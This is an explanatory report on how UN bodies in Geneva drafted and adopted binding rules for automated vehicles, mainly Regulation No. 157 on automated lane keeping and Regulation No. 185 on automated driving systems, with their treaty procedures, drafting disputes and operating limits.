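# Binding UN rules for how automated vehicles must behave

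## How an international vehicle rule becomes binding

Since 2020, United Nations bodies in Geneva have written binding rules for how a car must behave while software drives it. The first, UN Regulation No. 157, covers automated lane keeping systems (ALKS), which drive a car on motorway-type roads in place of the driver, and it sets many of the required behaviours as numbers. The second, UN Regulation No. 185, covers automated driving systems (ADS) in general and relies mainly on a safety argument that the manufacturer must document and defend. The drafters had to turn expectations such as "drive carefully" into wording that a test engineer can check and an official can sign. Their work is a useful example for anyone who wants enforceable rules for the behaviour of other AI systems.

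### What counts as automated driving

Regulators and engineers usually classify driving automation using a scale from SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers. The scale depends on two terms. The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment control of a vehicle's speed and direction, including the perception and decisions this requires but not the choice of where to go. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions, such as road type, speed and weather, in which the manufacturer intends the system to drive without human intervention.

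At level 0 the human does all the driving. At level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed, and at level 2 with both, but the human must still watch the traffic and correct the car. These lower levels were already becoming common two years ago, according to The Star's *UN* (2024), an AFP report on the UN rules. At level 3 the system does all the driving within its ODD and the human may stop driving, but must take over when the system asks. A level 4 system doesn't need a human to take over as long as it stays inside its ODD, and a level 5 system would drive anywhere a human could.

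The most important legal distinction is between levels 2 and 3. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) uses "automated driving system" only for levels 3 to 5, where the system performs the complete driving task. The UN rules follow roughly the same division. Assistance systems have their own rules, including Regulation No. 171 on driver control assistance systems, while Regulation No. 157 covers a level 3 system and Regulation No. 185 excludes assistance systems. A level describes how the manufacturer has divided the work between car and human, not how well the system drives, so a system that steers superbly but needs a driver to watch it is still level 2.

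The distinction between levels 3 and 4 has caused more difficulty. SAE and the International Organization for Standardization reworded it in 2021, as SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) reported.

### The bodies in Geneva

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) has 56 member states in Europe, Central Asia and North America, according to its handbook (UNECE, 2019). But any UN member may take part in its World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, known as WP.29, and join the forum's treaties. WP.29 meets every March, June and November, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026). Specialised working parties settle the technical detail before each session. GRVA is the working party for automated, autonomous and connected vehicles.

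GRVA in turn gives much of the drafting to informal working groups. Officials from Canada, China, the European Commission, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States co-chaired the group that wrote the ADS rules. Its four secretaries came from the American Automotive Policy Council, which represents US carmakers; the Japanese standards centre JASIC; SAE International; and OICA, the world association of vehicle manufacturers. The group held eleven hybrid and twenty-four online meetings in the two years before the vote. These details come from the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a site that tracks vehicle rules. CLEPA (the association of European parts suppliers), technical services (the organisations that test vehicles for governments) and various NGOs also appear in the reports.

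Industry is closely involved in drafting these rules, and the firms that must comply with them hold much of the knowledge the drafters need. A reader may reasonably find this uncomfortable, but other groups can also take part. At GRVA's session in May 2026, an expert from Sentient Futures, a non-profit concerned with animals and AI, proposed that the definition of "other road user" should include animals. Some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the experts noted that the draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, and they referred the question to the drafting group's July meeting.

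None of these organisations can vote, because only the states (and the European Union) that have joined a treaty can vote under it. They vote in a separate committee for each treaty. A secretariat note, GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026), names these committees as AC.1 for the 1958 Agreement and AC.3 for the 1998 Agreement. A news report that "WP.29 adopted" a rule refers to a vote in one of them.

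### The 1958 Agreement: one approval, many markets

Under the 1958 Agreement, most countries use type approval, in which an official body certifies, before sale, that a type of vehicle meets a regulation. The current text, Revision 3 (United Nations, 2016), sets out the procedure. A manufacturer submits a vehicle type to one country's approval authority, which may use a technical service for the tests and inspections. The authority must also check that the factory's controls will keep later vehicles the same as the approved one. If the type conforms, the authority grants the approval, and the manufacturer then certifies that each vehicle it puts on the market is identical to the approved product.

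The manufacturer gains mutual recognition, which means that every other party applying the same regulation must accept the approval without further testing, documentation, certification or marking. An approval from the German authority under Regulation No. 157 therefore also counts in Japan, but only for lane keeping.

This puts a great deal of trust in a single authority, but the treaty provides a remedy if that trust is misplaced. A country that finds non-conforming vehicles notifies the authority that approved them. If the vehicles breach the technical requirements, the approving country has three months to have the fault corrected, or up to six if no other party applying the regulation objects to an extension. In the meantime, other countries may ban the sale and use of the vehicles. If the fault is not corrected by the deadline, the approving country must withdraw the approval, temporarily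 or permanently.

A UN Regulation places a fairly narrow obligation on the governments that apply it. A country may keep its own national rules, but it must accept vehicles with a UN approval under the latest version of the regulation as an alternative to those rules. A manufacturer that wants this approval must meet the whole text. National or regional law determines whether every automated car sold in the country must also meet it. EU type-approval law makes some UN Regulations mandatory and accepts others as alternatives to EU legislation, as the European Commission explains. Australia belongs to the 1958 Agreement but issues no type approvals, and its delegate welcomed the ADS drafters' recognition of this, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A country can also stop applying a regulation on one year's notice, though the approvals it has already granted remain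 valid.

### The 1998 Agreement: a shared text without shared certificates

The United States instead relies on self-certification, in which manufacturers declare that their own vehicles comply. No official checks the vehicles beforehand, but the authorities may test samples from the market later. The United States, Canada and China have not joined the 1958 Agreement, as AFP noted in *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (The Straits Times, 2026).

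All three belong to the second treaty, the United Nations' *Agreement concerning the Establishing of Global Technical Regulations for Wheeled Vehicles* (1998), which has 40 parties, according to the United Nations treaty list. The parties agree global technical regulations and then put them into national law. Each uses its own method of certification and doesn't have to recognise certificates issued by the others.

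The voting rule is stricter than under the older treaty, but the resulting duty is weaker. A global technical regulation needs consensus, so one objection from a party present and voting can stop it. The objecting party must explain its reasons in writing within 60 days, or its objection counts as a vote in favour. Parties that abstain count as not voting. A party that votes yes must then submit the regulation to its domestic rule-making process and try to decide quickly whether to adopt it. It may decide not to, but must then notify the UN Secretary-General within 60 days and give its reasons. If it hasn't decided after a year, it must submit a progress report, and another for each further year of delay. It can also allow compliant vehicles onto its market without adopting the regulation.

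Countries are therefore bound only to consider the text and account for the outcome. This duty is weak, but it has some influence. In January 2026, before the vote, the US delegate told GRVA that her government intended to publish the draft global regulation on ADS for public comment, and the Chinese delegate described a national regulation based on the same draft with additional, more detailed provisions. Both statements are in the session reports collected by GlobalAutoRegs. The Chinese regulation shows the draft's influence, but its extra provisions could also make national rules diverge. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's note, describes the global regulation as a framework for how countries regulate and validate automated vehicles, which seems accurate.

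### Regulation No. 185, step by step

The drafters put nearly the same technical requirements into a UN Regulation and a global technical regulation. GRVA sent both texts to WP.29 in January 2026 with some provisions still in square brackets, which usually means the wording is not settled. In May, GRVA found that the drafting group had left out the agreed content of one working paper, so it corrected the texts and submitted them for a vote in June.

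AC.1 voted on Regulation No. 185 on 24 June 2026. Under the 1958 Agreement, at least half the parties must be represented, each country has one vote, and a new regulation needs four-fifths of those present and voting. The European Parliament's *United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) 'Revised 1958 Agreement'* records that Revision 3 raised the threshold from two-thirds. That revision took effect in September 2017. More than half of the 62 parties took part in the vote and they agreed unanimously, AFP reported in The Straits Times.

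After a successful vote, the regulation is still a draft. AC.1 must send it to the UN Secretary-General, who is the treaty's depositary (its official keeper) and notifies all the parties. They then have six months from the notification date to object. If more than one-fifth of them object, the regulation fails. Otherwise, it is adopted and enters into force when the six months end. The Secretary-General received the text of Regulation No. 185 on 28 July and notified the parties on 30 July, according to the depositary notice of the United Nations (2026). If the parties don't block it, it will enter into force at the end of January 2027.

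With 62 parties, it takes thirteen objections to exceed one-fifth and block a regulation. The European Union has one vote for each member state, so it could block one alone. It backed this regulation and nobody voted against, so a blocking minority looks very unlikely. As of early December 2026, Regulation No. 185 is not in force, and no authority can yet grant an approval under it. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave "roughly one month" as the expected wait, which the depositary notice contradicts. François Guichard, GRVA's secretary, told AFP to expect January 2027.

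Regulation No. 157 went through the same process six years earlier. AC.1 voted on it on 24 June 2020, the notification followed on 22 July, and it entered into force on 22 January 2021 (United Nations, 2020). It applied to 54 parties on the first day and now applies to 57. The number is high partly because the treaty treats a party's silence as consent, both to the regulation entering into force and to applying it. A party can opt out without blocking the regulation for the others.

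Amendments follow the same procedure, except that only the parties that apply the regulation take part. An amendment needs four-fifths of the votes and is then adopted unless more than one-fifth of those parties object within six months. The treaty record for Regulation No. 157 lists eleven notices of amendments between October 2021 and January 2026. That is fairly quick for a treaty text, but each change still takes most of a year from vote to effect, while manufacturers can change a car's behaviour overnight with a software update.

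The process under the 1998 Agreement was faster but achieved less. AC.3 established the global technical regulation, now GTR No. 26, on the day of the vote, with no waiting period. Twelve parties voted in favour, including the United States, China, Canada and the EU, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. These figures come from the official session report on GlobalAutoRegs; AFP reported thirteen votes in favour. Manufacturers don't have to comply until a government adopts the text, and governments that voted in favour don't owe their first progress reports until after June 2027.

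Older vehicle regulations often assume a driver with a steering wheel and pedals, so AC.1 also adopted 92 amendments that adapt them to automated vehicles, including vehicles without manual controls. In November 2026, GRVA submitted a guidance document to WP.29, GlobalAutoRegs' *GTR26 and UN R185 Guidance and Interpretation Document*, which is meant to help manufacturers, authorities and inspection bodies apply the new ADS rules consistently. Consistency matters because, under mutual recognition, one authority's approval holds in every country that applies the regulation, even if another authority would have rejected the evidence.

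### Traffic law is a separate layer

These rules cover the vehicle as a product. Traffic law determines whether anyone may use it on the road and who is responsible for its driving. It has a separate UN forum, WP.1 (the UNECE's Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety), which oversees the 1949 Geneva and 1968 Vienna conventions on road traffic. Both conventions require every vehicle to have a driver.

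This was an obvious difficulty for a car that drives itself, so WP.1 adopted an amendment to the Vienna Convention in September 2020. Belgium, France, Luxembourg, Portugal, the Russian Federation, Sweden and Switzerland formally proposed it, according to the Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad's *Amendments to Article 1 and new Article 34bis* (2021). The amendment entered into force on 14 July 2022, according to the Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank's *Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis* (2021).

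The amendment defines an automated driving system as hardware and software that exercise "dynamic control" of a vehicle on a sustained basis, a concept close to SAE's dynamic driving task. Its operative provision, Article 34 bis, appears in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and New Article 34 bis* (2021). Under this article, a vehicle controlled by such a system satisfies the driver requirement if the system complies with the country's technical regulations and any applicable international instrument on vehicles, and with the country's own law on how such vehicles may operate. A UN Regulation that the country applies is one of these international instruments, which is how WP.29's work enters traffic law.

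The Geneva Convention has no such article. The UK government (2021) told Parliament that the convention's parties had not pressed for one. It considered both conventions flexible enough already and thought the Vienna amendment only clarified the position. Other governments evidently saw more need for it. Article 34 bis also has effect only within the territory of the country whose rules the system meets. A car with a valid UN approval can therefore enter a country that accepts the vehicle for sale but whose traffic law does not yet allow the system to drive.

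## How the working parties drafted the lane-keeping rule

Regulation No. 157 grew out of an older steering rule, UN Regulation No. 79, which let a car steer itself only at speeds up to 10 km/h. That was enough for little more than parking, so a lane-keeping system that steered at motorway speed could not get approval. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automatically Commanded Steering Functions (ACSF)* gives this limit as the reason for setting up the ACSF informal working group. Germany proposed the group in February 2015. The chair of the parent working party thought the timetable very ambitious and recommended a more realistic date, according to UNECE's *Proposal to establish an informal working group on Automatically Commanded Steering Function* (2015).

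### From steering to driving

ACSF's parent body at the time was GRRF, the working party on brakes and running gear. ACSF sorted automated steering into lettered categories, and its 2016 draft for category B2 let drivers take their hands off the wheel. Edwards, Seidl and colleagues (2016), from the British transport research company TRL, reviewed that draft for the European Commission in *Study on the assessment and certification of automated vehicles*. They pointed out that the driver could be "out of the loop" for up to about three minutes, during which the car would have to manage without the driver. They recommended requirements similar to those for an SAE level 3 system, and thought these belonged more logically in a new regulation for automated vehicles than in a regulation on steering.

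Governments took nearly two more years to act on the same idea. In 2017, on a German proposal, WP.29 asked GRRF to address automation levels 3 and 4, according to UNECE. In May 2018 Germany was still submitting requirements for category B2 as changes to Regulation No. 79, the steering rule, according to the document list in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 79*. At GRVA's first session, in September 2018, Germany's expert said the work would go beyond the scope of that regulation, and GRVA agreed that ACSF should write a new one. GRVA also noted that the timeline was ambitious, according to UNECE's *Proposal for revised ToR and RoP of the IWG on ACSF* (2018).

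### Brackets, homework and numbers

The minutes of the group's January 2016 meeting, which accompany UNECE's *Consolidated draft amendment to enable the approval of ACSF > 10 km/h* (2016), show most clearly how it worked. Delegates went through the draft paragraph by paragraph. Where they couldn't agree, the chair assigned "homework", often to governments and industry together. For example, after Sweden asked about large animals, the Netherlands, Sweden and the carmakers' association OICA had to rework a clause on what the car must detect ahead of it.

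The draft limited how hard the car may corner, with the figure in square brackets to show that it was still open. CLEPA, the parts suppliers' association, thought that 1 m/s² might be too high for trucks and buses. The chair removed the brackets anyway but left CLEPA free to provide more input. So once the brackets are removed, a figure stands until someone gives a reason to change it.

Brackets also let a text move up the hierarchy before everyone is happy with it. In January 2022 GRVA sent an amendment on towards a vote but kept a passage on data recording in brackets, because the American co-chair of the data-recorder group wanted her members to read that passage first. The group was due to meet one working day after GRVA's session ended.

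Many clauses combine a functional requirement, which describes what the system must achieve, with a number that makes it testable. Germany explained that the system should slow down before a bend or start handing over to the driver, with a limit of 3 m/s². Some of these numbers came simply from bargaining. The chair suggested checking that the driver was still available with a sensor for seat occupancy or the seat belt, plus a check every 15 minutes for any driver activity, even adjusting the air conditioning. Sweden, which had asked for studies with sleeping drivers, wanted a check every five minutes. The Netherlands thought 15 minutes was too long, while OICA and CLEPA called the chair's proposal a good compromise.

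Three months later, UNECE's *Proposal to amend Par.5.6.1.x in R79* (2016) proposed a quite different interval, the time the car needs to travel 1,500 metres, up to a maximum of 180 seconds. A car takes 180 seconds to cover that distance at 30 km/h and about 42 seconds at 130 km/h. The maximum matches the three minutes that worried TRL at the end of the year, when Edwards and colleagues still judged the monitoring requirements for these systems not specific enough to ensure safe operation.

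Other numbers came from existing regulations. Korea's expert pointed out in 2021 that Regulation No. 157 had taken its reference deceleration values from Regulation No. 13-H, the braking rule for cars. Reusing values that governments have already accepted avoids another debate. But governments accepted these values for brakes that a human operates, and the values may or may not suit a computer.

UN regulations often require the manufacturer to demonstrate something "to the satisfaction of the technical service" when no numerical limit is available. This wording can cover designs that the drafters never imagined, but it also leads to inconsistency. Edwards and colleagues found that technical services applied the steering rule's annex on complex electronics in different ways. The researchers proposed that the technical service join the development process early, audit the manufacturer's confidential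 documents on site and keep records that would let someone else repeat the work.

The phrase also presupposes that a technical service exists. Canada, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, filed comments on self-certification in April 2019. Canada and the United Kingdom also drafted two versions of the clause on detection range, one for each treaty.

Later drafters made the strength of each requirement explicit. Regulation No. 171 on driver assistance, as published on EUR-Lex, explains the verbs it uses. "Shall aim to" marks a result that the system should generally achieve, though circumstances may prevent it. "Shall be designed to" marks a requirement that an assessor can verify more readily from the design, for instance from the control strategy, than from the car's performance. A plain "shall" has neither qualification.

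### The drafts of 2019 and 2020

Germany filed a consolidated draft of the new regulation on 10 January 2019. OICA and CLEPA filed a version with their own input the next day, and Germany revised its draft on 21 January. In between, the two associations also filed a table of activation conditions, already in its sixth version, another table on manual control and a paper on driver-initiated transition demands. Tables suit this kind of work well because an empty cell reveals a missing case that is easy to overlook in a sentence. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automatically Commanded Steering Functions* lists nine papers for that session, four from industry and two from Germany.

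By April the draft covered only systems for speeds below 60 km/h. A small drafting group produced a base document in July, and it went through five versions by early October. In June 2019, OICA and CLEPA had already gone above the group to WP.29 with a paper entitled "How to secure delivery of ALKS new UN Regulation?", listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157*. As the title suggests, the firms that the regulation would bind were also among those most eager to have it, because without it their systems could not get ordinary approval.

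The draft that reached GRVA in February 2020 still had empty sections. UNECE's *ALKS* (2020) explains that two other groups were writing the parts on validation and data storage. UNECE's *Working Party on Automated and Connected Vehicles* (2020) lists further papers from governments and industry. Germany defended its requirements for handling cars that cut in, OICA answered with its own criteria, and China commented on the test specifications.

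OICA also wanted the car to be able to change lanes during an emergency or a minimum risk manoeuvre (MRM), the automatic stop when the driver does not respond. It made the case in *Analysis of requirements for lane changes in Minimal Risk or Emergency Maneuvers* (2020), and the United Kingdom supported the proposal. GRVA could not agree to it "in the absence of corresponding provisions" on how such a lane change should work.

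GRVA's secretary merged the three groups' texts and produced two more revisions the same week, while delegates were still discussing the terms of a formula and the list of data to record. GRVA approved the result at its next session, on 3 and 4 March. By then, the UK's *Proposal for additional requirements to the ALKS Regulation* (2020) had supplied the missing provisions on lane changes, but GRVA had no time to review them and postponed them until September. AC.1 adopted the regulation on 24 June 2020. Of the 43 parties present, 42 voted in favour and one abstained (UNECE, 2020).

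The drafters met their deadline partly by leaving lane changes, speeds above 60 km/h, and trucks and buses out of the first version. According to the industry proposal in UNECE's *UN R157* (2021), the group limited itself to passenger cars "in order to deliver within the given timeline". Smaller gaps came to light before the rule was in force. In September 2020 France asked whether the car had to detect an approaching emergency vehicle. GRVA answered that in principle it did, as traffic rules require, and that someone should define "approaching emergency vehicle" as soon as possible. Russia's expert complained that the regulation used the word "system" inconsistently.

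### One clause from 2015 to 2020

The provisions on handing control back to the driver go back to November 2015, when the trade associations OICA and CLEPA set out the idea of a transition demand followed by a minimum risk manoeuvre (MRM) in *OICA-CLEPA input concerning automated steering transition demand and minimum risk maneouvre provisions* (2015). Delegates saw that timing matters little when the motorway ends, because the car is still working perfectly and can warn the driver early. Sudden events and failures are harder to handle.

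Japan expected the system to give the driver four seconds, and the Netherlands called that the bare minimum. The chair believed that manufacturers could achieve it by the time the rule took effect, which implies that some could not yet. According to UNECE, the meeting reached a consensus on four seconds in normal operation and an immediate warning in an emergency. OICA agreed to rewrite the paragraph.

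In January 2016 the group discussed how the driver could take back control from the system. The steering regulation already let the driver override the function "at any time and by deliberate action". The British delegate asked whether a small correction at the wheel would count as an override. Germany and the Japanese co-chair wanted the rule to say that the system "shall" switch off when the driver steers but "may" switch off when the driver brakes, which would give the manufacturer a choice only for braking. The group assigned the clause to Germany, the United Kingdom and OICA to work on after the meeting.

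In 2018 the Korean test institute KATRI compared how quickly people take over, by demographic group, behaviour and strength of warning. Japan filed its own text on transition demands and driver availability. UNECE's *ACSF/ALKS* (2018) records the principles the group set out in November for five sections of the new regulation, including one on transition demands. Two months later, *ALKS manual control matrix (version 3)* (2019), a table from the industry associations CLEPA and OICA, set out criteria for deciding which driver actions show an intention to take over, in an attempt to define "deliberate action". The associations followed it with worked examples of how the system should react to different inputs, and in July Germany filed its own paper on deactivation.

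The adopted paragraph 5.4.1 appears in the UK government's *Revised monitoring and control tests and assessment of ALKS against those tests*. It requires the system to recognise "all situations" in which it has to hand control back to the driver. The manufacturer must declare the types of situation and include them in its documentation. The paragraph gives no number of seconds because separate provisions cover the timing.

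In 2015 the delegates had mostly argued about how long the driver should get to take over. The adopted paragraph deals with when the car must ask the driver to do so, and it leaves the manufacturer to list those situations. That is sensible, since no committee could list every situation for every design. But the paragraph's requirement covers "all situations", and no test can confirm that a car meets it. An assessor can audit the documents, check the warnings in the car and go for a demonstration drive, the three checks that the British document lists beside the paragraph. The protection the paragraph gives therefore depends on how complete the manufacturer's list is. The regulation's introduction, in the text on the legal research site Lexploria, still says that the driver can override the system "at any time", much as the steering rule did.

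### The dispute over extending the rule

On 15 July 2020, three weeks after the vote, Germany filed two amendments, one to raise the maximum speed from 60 to 130 km/h and the other to permit lane changes. GRVA discussed them in September at its seventh session, held remotely because of the pandemic. According to the session report published by UNECE, the experts from Austria, China, Denmark, the European Commission, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom were "rather supportive" and suggested technical improvements.

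Switzerland opposed the higher speed because it was revising its traffic rules around the 60 km/h limit that governments had just adopted, and it considered a change at that point counterproductive. Japan, Canada and the United States supported neither proposal. They referred to WP.29's framework document on automated vehicles, which set the priorities for GRVA's work. Under that framework, one group (FRAV) was writing functional requirements for automated vehicles in general, and another (VMAD) was writing methods to validate them. Extending the lane-keeping rule quickly could settle questions before either group had reached them. Canada and the United States probably cared more about the general texts anyway, because they were not parties to the 1958 Agreement.

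Another objection was about the capacity of technical services and approval authorities. The expert from SAFE, a non-governmental participant, warned that level 3 systems were a challenge for them and wanted a clear roadmap. The supporters' best argument was that several governments were willing to do the work at once. GRVA referred the matter to AC.2, the committee that coordinates WP.29's programme.

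UNECE's *UN Regulation on Automated Lane Keeping System* (2020) describes the compromise AC.2 found. Interested experts could work on the extension and report to GRVA, but their text had to be consistent with the results of FRAV and VMAD. If those groups needed more time, GRVA would consider amending the lane-keeping rule again once they had finished. This allowed Germany and its supporters to start immediately while assuring the sceptics that the general rules would prevail.

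By February 2021 the positions had softened. Japan now supported the work, though it called the schedule ambitious. The American expert accepted higher speeds, more vehicle categories and emergency lane changes as one activity, but wanted "convenience" lane changes, which the car makes only to get ahead, left to FRAV. France thought the schedule ambitious and necessary, and complained that the group had not yet discussed basics such as deceleration and tyres. Owners replace tyres and fit different ones in winter, so a car may brake differently from the one the authority tested.

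The special interest group, as it became known, had hoped to finish by September 2021. GRVA took no decision that month. It received the formal proposals in January 2022 and sent them on for the June vote. The outcome went further than the American expert had wanted, because it covered regular lane changes as well as emergency ones.

### The amendments

WP.29 amends its regulations either through a supplement, which modifies the current version, or through a new "series of amendments", which creates a new version under which manufacturers can seek approval. The dates below come from GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*.

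| Version | In force | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 22 January 2021 | Passenger cars, up to 60 km/h |
| Supplement 1 | 30 September 2021 | Corrections and clarifications |
| Supplement 2 | 7 January 2022 | Permits another method of identifying software versions |
| Supplement 3 | 22 June 2022 | Trucks and buses; emergency vehicles; meaning of "detectable collision" |
| 01 series | 4 January 2023 | Up to 130 km/h; lane changes; more recorded data |

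Supplement 3 extended the rule to heavy vehicles, as OICA had asked in September 2020. It can be confused with the 01 series because it took effect in the week of the vote on that series. At the suggestion of Korea's expert, the supplement took its braking values for heavy vehicles from Regulation No. 13, the braking rule for those vehicles, with a minimum of 5 m/s².

The same supplement fixed a phrase in the original text. Paragraph 5.1.1 requires the car to stop after a "detectable collision", but the drafters had not settled what that meant, and OICA, CLEPA and the United Kingdom exchanged papers on it between March and September 2021.

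AC.1 has since adopted four supplements to the 01 series, which UNECE's *UN R157* (2022) describes. Most are technical, such as one on electromagnetic interference. The fourth, from June 2025, restricts the regular lane changes that the 01 series had permitted to roads where the system can assess and handle the speed of an approaching vehicle. Large trucks and buses may change lanes only where the target lane has a speed limit for all vehicles, which excludes the unrestricted stretches of the German autobahn. All 37 parties present voted for the supplement. In January 2026 GRVA sent another supplement to a vote in the package adapting older regulations to automated driving systems, according to UNECE's *UN R79* (2026).

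### Who did the writing

A few participants wrote most of the text. GlobalAutoRegs lists 53 papers for ACSF in 2019, counting revisions separately. OICA and CLEPA wrote 11 of them and Germany eight. The European Commission and only six other governments are listed as authors, and no consumer or road-safety organisation is. The pattern continued in the special interest group in 2021. Judging by the titles in GlobalAutoRegs' list, industry filed 29 papers there, Japan 24 and the Commission ten. Japan, which had declined to support the extension in 2020, did more than any other government to shape it.

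The governments that kept up with industry had the support of research institutes. Korea had KATRI, the Commission had its Joint Research Centre and paid for TRL's review, and Japan drew on its traffic safety laboratory. BASt, Germany's road research institute, says it played a major role in adapting Regulation No. 79. A country without such an institute can still vote, but it has little basis for challenging a manufacturer's claims about what is feasible.

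That disadvantage can weaken a rule. In January 2016 CLEPA told the group that no eye-recognition system was available for a high-volume production car, and the chair then proposed a 15-minute activity check. At the end of that year Edwards and colleagues reviewed the available driver-monitoring products and found that usable technology existed. Both statements may be true, since a technology can exist for years before anyone fits it cheaply. But a rule based on what suppliers can already mass-produce will be weaker than one that requires what is technically possible, and the suppliers knew more than anyone else in the group about the gap between the two.

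Counting papers is still a crude measure of influence. Industry lost on lane changes in February 2020, and the 15-minute interval it had welcomed was replaced by a far shorter one. Governments can also threaten to withhold the support a rule needs, which trade associations cannot. Japan's co-chair said in 2016 that Japan could not support the steering amendment without a data recorder, while OICA raised data protection and coordination with other groups. The lane-keeping rule does include a data recorder.

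Supplement 1 shows the usual division of labour, in which industry prepares the text and governments decide how much of it to keep. In September 2020 GRVA had many competing amendments, and the chair asked the interested parties to combine those that might win consensus. GlobalAutoRegs' register for that year lists the resulting document under the industry associations CLEPA and OICA. GRVA adopted the passages marked in green and yellow and told the secretariat to drop those in red.

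Approvals that cover several countries are still in dispute. A proposal in UNECE's *UN R157* would require an approving authority to notify the other countries concerned at least 30 days before granting one, and would require manufacturers to inform authorities before they apply. OICA and CLEPA do not support mandatory advance notice, but they would accept sharing, during the approval process, the safety documentation and a list of the territories where the system complies.

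## Operating limits: roads, speed, sensing range and local traffic law

Regulation No. 157 lets a car drive itself only where it can do so safely. A car cannot check a condition that vague, so the regulation uses more specific limits. Some, mainly on the type of road, apply to every manufacturer. Within those, each manufacturer declares a narrower operational design domain (ODD) for its own system. The car must confirm that it is within all these limits before it takes over and for as long as it drives.

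### Which roads

Under the 01 series, whose text the UN issued in March 2023 as Amendment 4 to Regulation No. 157, the system may drive only "on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are prohibited" and where a physical separation divides the two directions of traffic. Most motorways meet these conditions. Defining the roads by these features rather than as "motorways" is sensible because countries classify roads differently.

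According to the regulation's introduction, the road design must also prevent traffic from cutting across the car's path. The operative condition, in paragraph 6.2.3, omits this, so a road with a central barrier and a ban on pedestrians and cyclists could arguably meet the condition as written even if it had occasional gaps for crossing traffic. A careful authority would probably still object, because the system must also be free of unreasonable risk.

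A sensor can detect a legal ban on pedestrians only if a sign shows it, so the car will usually need a map and an accurate position. The regulation lets the manufacturer choose the method. Its annex on track tests does, however, mention map data, because a test track isn't a motorway and engineers may have to alter the car's road-type check before the system will switch on there. They must then make sure the change doesn't affect the results.

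The boundary concerns the design of the road, not who is on it. Pedestrians and oncoming vehicles are rare on motorways, but people do walk along them after a breakdown, and some drivers enter them in the wrong direction. The regulation therefore requires the system to respond to both.

### The manufacturer's own limits

The regulation's annex on safety defines the ODD in the usual way, but requires it to lie within the boundaries the regulation sets. Its examples of operating conditions include time of day, traffic and geography. The manufacturer enters the ODD on a form that becomes part of the approval. The form also covers the information for users, including what the driver must do when the car leaves the ODD.

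The rules set no minimum size for an ODD. A manufacturer could exclude night or rain, and has some reason to, because the authority selects test scenarios according to the ODD. But few people will pay for a system that rarely works. The authority can also look beyond the declared limits if it considers this justified, and may assess situations that "may or may not be part of the ODD", such as faded lane markings, traffic lights, emergency staff directing traffic or a wrong-way driver.

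### Seven conditions for switching on

The driver must switch the system on deliberately, and it may become active only if all seven conditions of paragraph 6.2.3 hold. The right-hand column below lists the evidence a car would typically need.

| Condition | Evidence |
|---|---|
| (a) The driver is in the seat with the belt fastened | Seat and buckle sensors |
| (b) The driver is available to take over | Driver monitoring |
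| (c) No failure affects safe operation | Fault diagnosis |
| (d) The data recorder (DSSAD) is working | A signal from the recorder |
| (e) Environmental and infrastructural conditions allow operation | Sensors, compared with the declared limits |
| (f) The self-check is positive | For example, the sensors have detected an object at their declared range since the car started |
| (g) The road is of the permitted type | Usually a map and the car's position |

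The system must keep checking these conditions while it drives. If one of them fails, it must immediately issue a transition demand, which asks the driver to take over, unless another paragraph of the regulation provides otherwise. These continuing checks matter more than the one at the start, because rain may well begin after the car has joined the motorway.

Condition (e) is the vaguest. On its own it is nearly circular, because it permits operation when conditions allow operation. In the track-test annex, the same check is whether conditions are "within system limits", which refers to the limits the manufacturer declared.

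Some of those limits are hard to monitor. Fog, for example, degrades the sensors that have to detect it. The regulation requires strategies for detecting conditions that shorten the sensors' range and compensating for them, for instance by slowing down, handing back control or not starting. The manufacturer describes its strategies and the authority assesses them.

Authorities also test the seven conditions unevenly. In the public road test, they must try to switch the system on in a city and on an unsuitable stretch of highway, to confirm that it won't activate. Trying this on a suitable road in the wrong weather or at the wrong time of day is only "Recommended", probably because an authority can drive into a city on any day but has to wait for fog. If a recommended scenario doesn't occur within 16 hours of testing, the manufacturer supplies results from its own tests. On the track, engineers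 may bring the car to its environmental limits artificially, but a wetted track doesn't closely reproduce a snowstorm at dusk. An authority can therefore confirm the road limit itself but may have to rely on the manufacturer's records for much of the weather limit.

### Speed and how far the car can detect

The regulation distinguishes two maximum speeds. The manufacturer declares the "specified maximum speed" for ideal conditions, and an engineer can check this figure once, at approval. The system selects the "maximum operational speed" for current conditions and must lower it when visibility drops.

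The 01 series raised the cap from 60 to 130 km/h, but a manufacturer may declare a speed above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre (the automatic stop). This is probably because a car stopped in a live lane is much more dangerous when the traffic behind it is fast.

This condition also determines what sensors the car carries. A system that only keeps its lane must detect what is ahead and beside it. One that changes lanes must also cover the road behind and an area extending at least 9 metres to the side, measured from the car's centreline.

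The regulation sets a minimum forward detection range for each speed, based on braking at 5 m/s². The braking distance is v²/(2a), where v is the speed in metres per second and a the deceleration. The last two columns of this table apply that formula to the regulation's figures.

| Declared maximum speed (km/h) | Minimum forward range (m) | Braking distance at 5 m/s² (m) | Time left over (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
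| 60 | 46 | 28 | 1.1 |
| 70 | 50 | 38 | 0.6 |
| 80 | 60 | 49 | 0.5 |
| 90 | 75 | 63 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 90 | 77 | 0.5 |
| 110 | 110 | 93 | 0.5 |
| 120 | 130 | 111 | 0.6 |
| 130 | 150 | 130 | 0.5 |

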